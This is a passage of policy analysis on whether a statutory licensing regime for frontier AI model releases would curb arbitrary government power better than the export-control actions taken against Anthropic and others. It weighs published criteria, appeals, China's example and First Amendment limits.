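The Anthropic order is the best evidence for the critics' fear of arbitrary power. Officials who were already fighting a company in court took its main product off the market with a confidential letter that gave no reasons. The Center for American Progress describes a worse scenario, in which an administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party. But Lutnick used existing export rules, so rejecting a statutory license would leave that power in place.

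In June, a statute with published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and appeals would have required Lutnick to name the standard that Fable failed, and a judge could have asked whether eight other models failed it too. None of the three cases tested that kind of license, so they can't show whether it would catch dangerous models or how long reviews would take. There is also no way to tell whether the delays to Fable and GPT-5.6 prevented an attack.

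China's review criteria are mostly public and still serve political control, so publishing criteria may not be enough to prevent political misuse. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably rule out a test for political opinions, but it wouldn't stop officials from applying a vague safety requirement more strictly to a company they disliked. A licensing statute would also give officials authority over every covered release, whereas export controls let them intervene only occasionally and under a disputed legal theory.
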